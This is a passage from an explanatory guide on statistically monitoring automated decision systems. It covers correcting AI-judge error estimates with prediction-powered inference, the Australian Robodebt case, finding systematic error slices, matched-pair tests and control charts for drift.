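Here m is the measured rate and t is the corrected rate. Labelling more decisions with the judge shrinks only the first term. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* warns that the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a version of the interval that adds a few imaginary cases to each count, which makes it more reliable in small samples.

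Lee and colleagues also give a rule for how many correct and wrong cases to include in a test set. In the example with r = 0.80 and f = 0.03, the rule gives about six correct decisions for every error. With 500 expert labels and 100,000 decisions marked by the judge, the margin is about 2.1 percentage points for that split and 2.7 for an even split.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that doesn't require separate estimates of r and f. The monitor has humans label a random sample of the outputs and subtracts the error rate they find from the rate the judge finds in the same sample. The monitor then subtracts this difference from the rate the judge finds across all outputs.

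Suppose an AI judge labels 100,000 outputs and marks 6.0% as errors. Humans then label a random 500 of them. The judge marked 32 of the 500, or 6.4%, but the humans find only 21 errors, or 4.2%. The judge therefore overstates the rate by 2.2 points, and the corrected estimate is:

6.0% − (6.4% − 4.2%) = 3.8%

The margin of error depends on how often the judge and the humans disagree about individual outputs, which the two totals don't show. Suppose the 500 break down like this:

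| | Humans: wrong | Humans: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: wrong | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Judge: correct | 5 | 463 | 468 |
| Total | 21 | 479 | 500 |

For each output, the monitor records the judge's label minus the human label, counting an error as 1 and a correct output as 0. The difference is +1 for 16 outputs, −1 for five and 0 for the other 479. The standard error of the corrected estimate is:

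√(variance of the differences ÷ 500 + variance of the judge's labels ÷ 100,000)

The first term accounts for more than 99% of the variance, and the margin is about 1.8 points. Having the judge label another million outputs would barely change the margin.

The human labels alone would also have given a margin of about 1.8 points. The judge didn't narrow it because it disagrees with the humans on 21 outputs, as many as the system got wrong. Roughly, basic prediction-powered inference improves on the human labels alone only when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the system it is judging.

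A tuned version called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, λ, which is close to 1 for an excellent judge and 0 for a useless one. The best weight here is about 0.49:

4.2% + 0.49 × (6.0% − 6.4%) = 4.0%

The margin falls to 1.4 points. A monitor can get almost the same estimate by treating marked and unmarked outputs as two strata. In the sample, half the marked outputs and 5 of the 468 unmarked ones are actually wrong. At these rates, the full set of 100,000 outputs would contain about 3,000 errors among the 6,000 marked and about 1,000 among the 94,000 unmarked.

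The 500 outputs have to be a random sample because the method assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes, equally often, on the outputs nobody checked. If humans had reviewed only outputs that the judge marked, they would have found half of them wrong, put the error rate at 3.0%, and missed the 1,000 errors among the unmarked outputs. If they had chosen short files to save time, they would have learned only how the judge performs on short files. A risk-weighted random sample also works if the calculation uses the weights.

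The same method works when people replace the AI judge. The agency could have ordinary reviewers label 10,000 decisions and a panel of experts label a random 500 of those, then use the experts' labels to correct the error rate estimated from the reviewers' labels.

### Choosing between the methods

The methods give similar estimates for these 100,000 outputs, but their precision differs. The table uses the same 500 human labels throughout.

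| Method | Estimated error rate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge without correction | 6.0% | ±0.1 points |
| Human labels alone | 4.2% | ±1.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.7% | ±2.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.8% | ±1.8 points |
| PPI++ | 4.0% | ±1.4 points |

The judge's uncorrected estimate is the least accurate but has by far the narrowest margin of error, because that margin covers only sampling error and not the judge's mistakes.

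Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this ranking of the corrections holds more generally. If the human labels are a random sample and every label is simply right or wrong, PPI++ is the most precise in large samples, followed by basic prediction-powered inference and then Rogan–Gladen.

They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They used three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and two AI judges. In each of 1,000 trials, the methods received a random tenth of the human votes and the judge's verdicts on the rest. The 90% intervals were on average 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for the basic version and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. An interval 96 points wide rules out almost no possible percentage. Rogan–Gladen divides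 by r − f, which was small because both judges were weak, and dividing by a small number magnifies every uncertainty. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the uncorrected judge's interval never contained the true rate.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen when the human-labelled cases have a different error rate from the outputs the monitor wants to assess. This is common because test sets take a lot of work to build, so organisations reuse them. Suppose half the cases in the agency's test set are errors, and the judge again has r = 0.80 and f = 0.03. The judge would mark 41.5% of the test set as wrong, 8.5 points below the true 50%. Prediction-powered inference would add those 8.5 points to the measured 6% and give 14.5%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 3.9%.

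This advantage depends on the judge having the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in both sets of cases. Ameur and colleagues show that the correction can fail badly when these rates differ. They cite an analysis in which three judges graded AI agents' work on websites and recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of the agents' runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, a Rogan–Gladen correction with one fixed pair of error rates produced 95% intervals that contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time. Intervals from methods that used a random human audit of each agent's work contained it about 94% to 95% of the time.

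A monitor who can get human labels for a random sample of current outputs should therefore use PPI++. A monitor who has only a separate test set can fall back on Rogan–Gladen, but needs some evidence that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the test set as on live cases. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses. That takes many more labels, since each group needs enough outputs with errors and enough correct ones.

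### How much human work a judge can save

The saving depends on R², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. If humans label n outputs and the judge labels all N, PPI++ is about as precise as a larger human-only sample of this size:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 − R² × (1 − n/N))

In the example, R² is about 0.36, so the 500 human labels are worth about 775.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the same relationship to plan a study. The judge labels every item, then humans label a subset chosen so that each item's chance of selection is known. Suppose an investigator wants as precise an estimate as 200 human reviews alone would give, and expects an R² of 0.70. If the judge labels 2,000 items, 65 human reviews are enough. The number of human reviews can't fall below 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60, however many items the judge labels.

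The plan relies on a guess about R², usually from a small pilot. If the true value were 0.36 instead of 0.70, the 65 reviews would be worth only about 100. Kim recommends planning with a cautiously low value or trying a range of values. She also assumes that disagreement among human reviewers is noise rather than a sign that the standard is unclear.

One overall figure for a judge can hide large differences between tasks. Kim cites a study of 21 aspects of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI (kappa) ranged from 0.17 to 0.86. Humans should review more of the cases where the judge predicts human answers poorly, although in Kim's examples this reduced the total number of human reviews by at most 12.9%.

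In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved a stricter limit. If the judge's labels are right no more often than the outputs it is judging, R² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at best double the value of the human labels. This limit applies to the agency's judge because it agrees with the humans on 95.8% of outputs, and the system is right on the same percentage. A judge that marked every output as correct would also agree with the humans 95.8% of the time, but it would save no work.

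In experiments with 2024 models on exam questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that AI judges cut the number of human labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Today's models may be better judges, but the systems they judge have improved too, and the limit on this reduction depends on which of them makes more mistakes. The limit is higher when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge that made a quarter as many mistakes as the system could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of eight.

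Even a modest saving in human labels can be useful. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers compared three versions of a search system using 8,400 AI judgments and 100 human labels, which took experts two hours. The corrected estimates ranked the versions in the same order as a later test with customers, while the AI judgments alone couldn't tell them apart. On a public dataset, combining 30 human labels with AI judgments gave estimates as precise as about 48 human labels would have given alone. Labelling 60,000 searches with the stronger of two models cost $946, but labelling 3,000 would have given nearly the same precision.

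### What a monitor must know to use a judge

The calculations above take a few lines of code, and free software can do them. Most of the skill is in setting up the comparison so that the calculations are valid. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives practical guidance, based partly on millions of simulated trials.

The monitor should first check whether human reviewers can agree with each other. Arawjo considers an AI judge worthwhile only if two people would reach at least "substantial" agreement. The agency's reviewers, with a kappa of 0.52, would fall short of that, so the agency should clarify its standard before it writes a prompt for a judge.

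The cases used to improve the judge must be separate from the cases used to correct for its mistakes. Suppose the monitor reads the 500 human labels, notices that the judge is too strict about missing payslips and rewrites the prompt. The judge will then do better on those 500 than on the other 99,500, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo counts even informal adjustments of this kind as cheating.

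Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or version under comparison, and his software won't report corrected results with fewer than 15. Those minimums are far too low for rare errors. At an error rate of 4%, 30 random outputs contain about one error, so reviewers can learn almost nothing from them about what the judge misses.

He also suggests aiming for an R² of at least 0.4 and not using the judge at all if it is below 0.2. The agency's judge, at 0.36, is in between. If a human review takes half an hour, a judge that makes 500 reviews as informative as 775 saves nearly 140 hours, which probably justifies the work of using it. That work would be harder to justify for a sample of 50.

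The correction is needed even when the judge and humans agree closely. In one of Arawjo's simulations with right-or-wrong labels, their agreement had a kappa of 0.81, which counts as "almost perfect". Tests on the judge's raw labels still found a difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. This can happen when a judge favours a feature that one system's outputs have more often. In a constructed example, a judge that rewarded length rated two versions of a feedback tool about equal. After a correction based on 15 human labels for each version, the one that wrote shorter feedback was ahead by 1.4 points out of 25.

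Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority answer doesn't reliably remove such biases. If the judge is right 80% of the time on one kind of case, the majority of three independent answers is right 90% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time on another kind, the majority is right 35% of the time. As Ameur and colleagues point out, majority voting can therefore increase or reduce the overall bias.

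The monitor also needs to record the judge's exact model version, prompt and settings, because changing any of them can change the judge's error rates and invalidate the old correction.

Perfect agreement can also be misleading. If a judge matches the humans on all 30 outputs in a sample, prediction-powered inference treats it as flawless and makes no correction. By the rule of three, the judge could still be wrong on up to 10% of all outputs, which is more than the error rate most monitors are trying to measure.

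## Finding errors that share a cause

A system can have a low error rate and still fail one group of people badly. Suppose 1% of the agency's decisions, or 10,000 a year, concern self-employed people who apply on paper. The system gets 40% of these wrong because it often takes a business's turnover for its profit. Among all other decisions, the error rate is 0.6%. The overall rate is then:

0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 0.6% = 0.4% + 0.6% = 1.0%

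This slice produces two-fifths of all the errors but adds only 0.4 percentage points to an overall error rate that most managers would be happy with. A random sample of 500 decisions would contain about five from the slice, about two of them wrong, and about three unrelated errors. In about 40% of such samples, reviewers would find at most one error from the slice, so they would have no pattern to notice.

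A larger sample would help here unless the reviewers' standard and the system contained the same mistake, as happened in Australia.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover benefits that it believed it had overpaid. Like Michigan's MiDAS, the scheme applied fixed rules and did not use machine learning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved, sets out the calculation:

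1. The Department of Human Services took a person's employment income for a whole year from tax records.
2. It spread this income evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared each fortnight's share with the income that the person had declared for that fortnight when claiming benefits.
4. If the share was higher, it asked the person to explain the difference, and it demanded repayment from anyone who couldn't.

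Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. The calculation averaged this over the year, assigning A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the person appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Deanna Amato had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit, according to an article by Peter Whiteford on Austaxpolicy. Her court case led the government to concede in 2019 that the method was unlawful.

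Australian law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so averaging was reliable only for people with steady earnings. Whiteford analysed government data for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, and found very few such people. Among recipients who had earnings, the share with a stable income over the year ranged from less than 3% for youth payments to between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. The data went back to 2010, so an analyst could probably have made the same check before the launch.

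The averaging fault was widespread. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaged earnings, which was 76% of those who had gone through the online system. These are the department's own figures, as given in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the royal commission's overview.

Internal checks could miss such a common fault because each calculation correctly applied a wrong rule. A reviewer who recalculated the debts under the department's rules would have marked nearly all of them as correct. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, made much the same mistake in April 2017, when he reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information and that its rules accurately reflected the law. A reviewer could find the fault only by comparing the debts with the legislation or with people's payslips.

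### Who noticed, and why the scheme continued

In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, were the first to notice the problem. In late 2014, before the scheme began, they compared the proposal with the Social Security Act and warned that averaging might not be consistent with it.

Staff noticed the fault because they saw individual cases. A former employee quoted by Riotact (2023) wrote that colleagues had recognised it from the start, but that managers told them to stop raising it. The Canberra Times reports that in January 2017 Colleen Taylor, a front-line officer, wrote to warn the head of the Department of Human Services that people were misleading her about the scheme.

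Recipients noticed when the debts didn't match what they had earned. The media reported their stories widely from December 2016, three months after the department had moved from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. That same month, the national body for community services told the minister that averaging was producing inaccurate debts.

Tribunal members who heard appeals noticed the fault because they asked what evidence supported each debt. One member, the law professor Terry Carney, issued the first of his five rulings against averaging in March 2017. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister cites the commission's count of at least 424 tribunal cases about averaging. As far as the commission's overview shows, nobody found the fault by sampling debts.

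Most of these people reported what they found, and the scheme continued anyway. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that an assistant director at the Department of Human Services objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. In 2015 trials, only about 40% of people made contact after receiving a letter, so the system would average most people's income by default. The department launched the full scheme without properly evaluating those trials.

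Some officials also deceived the people who were supposed to check the scheme, which better sampling would not have prevented. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for the Cabinet. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct.

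The handling of the tribunal's rulings was a more ordinary failure that any agency could repeat. The Department of Human Services treated each ruling as evidence of a mistake in that case alone. It recalculated that person's debt from other evidence and went on averaging everyone else's income. It didn't appeal, and as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains, an appeal would have made the cases public.

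The manager of the appeals branch told the royal commission that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 decisions per person per year. Searching the text for "averaging" would presumably have been quicker than reading every decision.

In September 2019 the government's chief legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, concluded that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. Two months later, the government stopped relying on averaging alone. It eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.75 billion.

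### Breaking down the error rate

A monitor looking for systematic errors usually starts by taking a set of reviewed decisions and calculating the error rate separately for groups defined by recorded attributes, such as language, office or type of form. Suppose reviewers have checked 2,000 randomly chosen decisions at the agency and found 20 errors.

| | Online | Paper | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 1 wrong of 80 (1.3%) | 8 wrong of 20 (40%) | 9 wrong of 100 (9%) |
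| Everyone else | 9 wrong of 1,600 (0.6%) | 2 wrong of 300 (0.7%) | 11 wrong of 1,900 (0.6%) |
| All | 10 wrong of 1,680 (0.6%) | 10 wrong of 320 (3.1%) | 20 wrong of 2,000 (1.0%) |

The system handles both paper forms and self-employed people well unless they occur together. Someone who looked only at the totals would miss this and conclude that it has some trouble with paper forms and more with self-employed people. The 40% is a rough figure because it comes from only 20 decisions (95% Wilson interval 22% to 61%), but even the lower end is far above the rate for everyone else.

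*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) defines two measures for deciding whether a pattern is worth attention. Coverage is the share of all errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of errors that fit the pattern divided by the number of correct decisions that fit it. "Self-employed" has a coverage of 9 ÷ 20, or 45%, and an error ratio of 9 ÷ 91, or 0.10. "Self-employed and on paper" has almost the same coverage, at 40%, but an error ratio of 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. The narrower description is much more useful because it includes far fewer correct decisions.

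Breaking down error rates by attribute takes little work, but it can't reveal a pattern if nobody recorded the attribute that matters. An agency that doesn't store applicants' first language can't calculate an error rate by language. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten attributes with five values each give 50 groups, 1,125 combinations of two attributes and 15,000 combinations of three. With 2,000 reviewed decisions, each combination of three would contain 16 on average.

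### False alarms

Checking many groups produces patterns that aren't real. A test at the 5% level flags a group when a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance no more than 5% of the time. If a monitor tests 200 groups and none has a special problem, the test will still flag about ten. The group that looks worst will also look much worse than it is. If the true error rate is 4% in every group and reviewers check 50 decisions in each of the 200 groups, there is a 94% chance that at least one group will show an error rate of 12% or more.

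The remedy is to confirm each pattern on a fresh sample. The monitor writes down a description of the group, draws new decisions that fit it and has reviewers judge them. For the paper forms, 20 new decisions would be enough. Reviewers would find three or more errors in about one sample in 1,000 if the group's true error rate were 1%, and in more than 99% of samples if it were 40%. At half an hour each, the 20 reviews would take ten hours. If the monitor retests ten spurious patterns at the 5% level, on average 0.5 of them will pass.

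When new cases are scarce, the monitor can set a stricter threshold instead. Dividing the 5% by 200, as with the upper limits for ten regional offices, keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it will miss many real problems in small groups. A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged patterns.

Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) show in *SubROC* how badly an uncorrected search can do. Their software searches combinations of up to four attributes for groups on which a model performs unusually badly. They split each dataset, found groups in one part and tested them in another, correcting for the false discovery rate. Across five datasets and two common performance measures, a plain search produced 50 worst-looking groups, of which only five passed the test. Most of the groups were close to the minimum size of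 20, where chance has the most influence.

The full version of the software favours larger groups, and many more of its findings passed the test. Siegl and colleagues also planted a fault by reversing a model's scores for a group of 54 people. The plain search missed the group, while the full version ranked it first, but only with one of three performance measures. On datasets with fewer than 2,500 cases to search, the test rejected almost every finding. An agency with 2,000 reviewed decisions should therefore check a short list of groups chosen in advance and not expect much from an exhaustive search.

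*Divisi* (2025) describes an interactive tool for exploring groups and warns that testing too many gives false positives, especially in small datasets. The tool in *Tempo* (2025) checks that a group stands out both in the data used to find it and in a separate evaluation set.

Faults like Robodebt's don't need this kind of test. Someone who reads the law and sees that a rule contradicts it has found a systematic error without searching through groups, and only has to work out how many people the error affects.

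### Reading and sorting the errors

Reading the wrong decisions one by one can reveal patterns in details that no database field records. The monitor collects perhaps 100 errors with their full files and writes a sentence about each, describing the first step that went wrong, because later mistakes often follow from it. The monitor then groups similar sentences into types, defines each type and counts the cases. A second person sorts some of the same errors using only the definitions. If the two disagree, the definitions probably need revising.

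The usual advice is to keep reading errors until no new type appears. By the rule of three, if the last 30 errors contained no new type, unseen types could still make up as much as 10% of all errors. This is only approximate, because the monitor stops when a run without new types occurs. Another estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of errors read. If six types have each appeared once among 100 errors, the next error has about a 6% chance of being a new type.

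Simple random samples contain so few errors that monitors also read errors from risk-weighted samples, appeals and caseworkers' corrections. These sources are good for discovering types of error, but monitors must weight the errors to estimate how common each type is. In the agency's stratified sample, a type that appeared 20 times among the high-risk errors would represent 1,000 wrong decisions, and a type that appeared once among the other errors would represent about 1,633.

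Reading only errors can also suggest causes that aren't there. If 40% of all files contain a handwritten letter, finding one in 40 of the 100 errors is no evidence that the letters cause errors. The monitor can check for this by comparing the errors with a few dozen correct decisions of the same kind. But sorting errors can't reveal the ones that reviewers marked as correct, so it would have missed Robodebt's averaging if the reviewers had trusted the rule.

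Language models can do some of the sorting. Stringham and colleagues used sets of exam and school mathematics questions for which they already knew where various models did badly. They gave all the wrong answers to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and asked it what those answers had in common. A second model scored how well the descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (a perfect match). Average scores ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 across seven tests, compared with 2.4 to 3.1 for a published method that first clustered the questions. The researchers considered descriptions that score 4 generally detailed enough to use, but said those that score 3 often leave out something important.

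Today's models would probably do better. However, the scores measure only whether a method found the known patterns, not how many false ones it also listed. A monitor should treat a model's list of error types as guesses to confirm on new cases.

### Automated slice discovery

Researchers have also built tools that look for groups nobody has named. A typical tool takes cases labeled right or wrong and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar cases. It then groups cases with similar embeddings into clusters and picks out the clusters with many errors. A person or a language model describes what the cases in each of these clusters have in common.

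Domino, a 2022 method for images, is the standard point of comparison. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) tested a newer method against Domino and two others on a benchmark of 886 settings with known slices. The newer method came first, and Domino usually came second.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on four image datasets, again with known slices. For each known slice, the researchers took the best-fitting discovered slice and looked at its ten most typical images. With ordinary image classifiers, 44% to 75% of the images Domino selected belonged to the known slice. The researchers' own method reached 78% to 100%, but it works only with models that first predict human-readable attributes, such as "dark skin", and base their answer on those. Someone has to supply these attributes for the training data. In both papers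 the researchers' own method performed best, so a monitor should expect somewhat worse results on other data.

The ten most typical cases in a slice can also show a pattern that hardly applies to the rest. On a dataset of birds photographed against land or water, 53% of the top ten images in the slice Domino discovered belonged to the known slice, but only 5% of all the images in the discovered slice did.

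Automatic descriptions of errors can be wrong. When a classifier mistook some women for men, one tool attributed the errors to the word "native", and another, Domino, described them as "man". An agency that acted on such a description could spend months collecting the wrong data.

People also misread these slices. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 participants slices from Domino and another tool, along with random sets of errors. The participants wrote 180 hypotheses about where an object detector failed, and the researchers tested each one on new images that fitted the description. Hypotheses based on the tools' slices were correct more often than those based on the random sets. But hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when most images in the slice matched the participant's description, and participants often described the same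 slice differently.

A cluster of errors leaves out the cases that the system got right. For example, a tool might group twelve wrong decisions about students, although the system handles most students well. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore recommends gathering all the cases that fit a description before testing that description.

Newer work on language models groups failures by how the model fails instead of by topic. *ProbeLLM* (2026) includes this information in the embedding, then describes each cluster partly by contrasting its borderline failures with similar questions that the model answered correctly. *FailureScope* (2026) looked at 1,253 difficult tasks and 18 models, and found that grouping tasks by which models failed them worked better than grouping them by their text. The grouping was much better than chance, but the clusters were not sharply separated, and one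 of them contained 278 tasks. A benefits agency with a single system doesn't have several models' answers to compare, but it could do something similar by grouping decisions according to what its caseworkers corrected.

### Matched pairs

A matched-pair test checks whether one attribute affects the system's decisions. The monitor copies a set of real or invented files, changes one detail in each copy and runs both versions through the system. If the detail should make no difference but the two decisions differ, at least one of them is wrong, so the monitor can detect the error without establishing the correct answer.

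Suppose the agency runs 1,000 pairs that differ only in the applicant's name, with a common local name in one version and a foreign name in the other. In 970 pairs, both versions get the same decision. In 24, the system refuses only the version with the foreign name, and in the other six it refuses only the one with the local name. If the name had no effect, the 30 unequal pairs should split roughly evenly, and a split of 24 to 6 or worse would occur about once in 700 tests. The foreign name raises the refusal rate by (24 − 6) ÷ 1,000, or 1.8 percentage points.

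Social scientists have long tested employers this way, by sending them matching résumés under different names. Software is easier to test because testers can give it two versions of the same file, which might make an employer suspicious.

Some pairs of files should produce different decisions. One file could show earnings of A$1,000 every fortnight for a year, and the other A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then nothing. Under Australian law, the second person was entitled to more support during the months without work. If the employer had reported only the yearly total, Robodebt's calculation would have treated them alike, so this one pair would have revealed the error to anyone who knew the law.

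The test covers only attributes that somebody thought of changing. The altered files can also be unrealistic, for instance if the monitor changes an applicant's age to 19 but leaves 30 years of work history. If the system's answers vary from run to run, some pairs will differ by chance, so the monitor should also run identical copies to see how often that happens.

### Complaints, appeals and corrections as leads

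Appeals can't give a reliable error rate, as the Michigan figures showed, but one well-argued appeal can reveal a wrong rule that affects thousands of people. The monitor reads complaints and rulings to find possible causes, then searches the decision log for other cases with the same features and samples those. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency set up a system for identifying tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bringing them to senior officials. It also called for better ways for front-line staff to report problems.

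Caseworkers' corrections may be the fastest source of leads. The arrears fault produced 10,000 wrong refusals a year, or about 45 per working day across the agency. If caseworkers caught most of them and had to choose a reason whenever they changed a decision, "lump sum in arrears" would probably be the most common reason within a week. The software must store the original proposal as well as the final decision, or there will be no record of the correction.

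These sources contain the least information about people who don't complain. Robodebt sent letters to the addresses on file, but some of the debts went back five years and many recipients had moved. People who never received a letter could not contest it, and the system averaged their income by default. So a lack of complaints from a group is not evidence that the system treats it well.

### Tracing a pattern to its cause

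Once a pattern has appeared again in a fresh sample, the monitor has to find which part of the system produces it. The same pattern can have very different causes, and Robodebt had several faults besides averaging.

| Where the fault is | How to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Compare the stored data with the original documents | Robodebt failed to match some employers' names and counted the earnings twice |
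| Rule | Work out the answer by hand from the law | Robodebt averaged yearly income over fortnights |
| Model | Change one input at a time and run the case again | An image model in Konforti and colleagues' tests misread the digit 3 as 2 |
| Interface | Watch people use the screens and letters | Robodebt asked people to confirm their yearly income without warning them that it would average the figure |

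Starting with the data makes sense because a correct rule or model will give wrong answers if its input is wrong. The monitor can follow a few wrong decisions and similar correct ones through each stage, and note where the wrong ones first diverge from the correct ones.

A more convincing check is to add and remove the suspected cause. *TRUE* (2026) does this to study reasoning errors in language models, inserting a suspected flaw into problems that the model solved and removing it from problems that it got wrong. At the agency, the monitor could copy 50 correctly decided online applications from self-employed people onto paper forms, and enter 50 wrongly decided paper applications online. If the system now gets 20 of the first 50 wrong and 49 of the second 50 right, the fault almost certainly lies in how it handles the paper form. The monitor could then type the correct profit figure into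 the paper cases to find out whether the system misreads the form or misuses a figure it has read correctly.

The monitor should also ask why only 40% of the paper applications go wrong. Suppose the agency has two editions of the form in circulation, and the newer one swaps the boxes for turnover and profit. If 40% of paper applicants use the newer edition, the system may be getting nearly all of those applications wrong and almost none of the others. The original description of the slice was accurate but too broad. If the agency had acted on it, it might have retrained the system on thousands of paper forms when it only needed to correct the position of two boxes.

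Konforti and colleagues distinguish two causes of error in machine-learning models that need different fixes. Sometimes the model misidentifies an attribute, as with the digit 3, and needs more examples of the confusing variants. It may also identify every attribute correctly but have been trained on few examples that combine them, in which case it needs more examples of that combination. In one dataset of faces, only about 1.5% of men had blond hair and no big nose, compared with about 22% of women, and the model often misclassified these men as women.

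After the repair, the monitor reruns the failed cases and a random sample of cases the system had decided correctly, because a change that fixes errors on paper forms can cause errors on online ones. The repair does not reverse past refusals, so the agency still has to search its records for every paper application on the new form and decide it again, including applications older than the six months for which the law requires it to keep logs.

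## Detecting change over time

An audit measures the error rate for the period its sample came from. Suppose the agency audits 457 decisions a year, and reviewers find 9 errors one year (2.0%) and 14 the next (3.1%). Even if the underlying error rate had stayed the same, a difference at least that large would occur about three times in ten. If the rise is real, the agency can't tell from the two figures whether it began in January or November, so it doesn't know which decisions to revisit.

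Drift is common enough to plan for. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) cites a study by Vela and colleagues which found that performance declined in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but it warns that this figure doesn't predict what share of deployed tools will get worse.

### What can change

The inputs change when different people apply or the agency redesigns a form. The system changes when someone updates the model, edits its prompt or alters the software around it. The standard changes when parliament amends the benefit rules, or when reviewers gradually become stricter. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) lists new diagnostic criteria and reporting standards among the causes of drift in medical AI, alongside new patients and new scanners.

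A monitor can distinguish these causes with a fixed set of old cases. Each month, the agency runs the same 200 files through the system and mixes some old decisions into the reviewers' queue. If the system answers the old files differently, it has probably changed. If reviewers find more errors in the same old decisions, their standard has changed. If neither has happened but the error rate among new decisions is rising, the inputs are the likely cause. The monitor can't use the old files to learn how the system handles a form introduced after they were chosen, so the agency still needs a fresh random sample every week.

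### A control chart for the weekly error rate

The engineer Walter Shewhart invented the control chart in the 1920s to separate ordinary variation in manufacturing from changes worth investigating. For an error rate, the monitor plots each week's result and draws an alarm limit three standard deviations above the baseline, following the formula in University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart*:

upper limit = p + 3√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

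Suppose the agency's baseline is 2% and reviewers check 400 random decisions a week, which takes about 200 hours. The standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points, so the limit is 4.1% and the chart signals when reviewers find 17 or more errors.

If the true error rate stays at 2%, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 300 weeks. If the rate rises to 4%, the chart signals in about 43% of weeks, so the average wait is just over two weeks. But if it rises to 3%, the chart signals in only about 10% of weeks. The average wait is ten weeks, during which the agency would make about 1,900 more wrong decisions than usual, and there is a 36% chance that ten weeks pass without an alarm.

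Lowering the limit to two standard deviations would let the chart detect a rise to 3% sooner, after about three weeks on average. It would also produce a false alarm about every 31 weeks. That may be tolerable on a single chart, but an agency with 30 such charts for different offices and languages would get about one false alarm a week.

The lower limit would be −0.1%, so the chart can't flag a week in which reviewers find no errors, even though they probably missed some.

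### Adding up small excesses

The control chart treats each week separately. Six weeks with 12, 9, 14, 11, 13 and 12 errors would not trigger it, although the agency expects only eight errors a week. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the excess:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + this week's errors − 10)

The 10 subtracted each week lies between the eight errors expected at a 2% error rate and the 12 expected at 3%. While the system performs normally, the subtraction usually keeps the sum near zero. In the six weeks above, the sums are 2, 1, 5, 6, 9 and 11. With an alarm limit of 10, the chart signals in week six.

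The table compares the average number of weeks until an alarm, starting from a sum of zero.

| True error rate | Control chart, limit 4.1% | CUSUM chart, limit 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (false alarm) | About 300 | About 360 |
| 3% | 10 | 5.5 |
| 4% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 6% | 1.1 | 1.2 |

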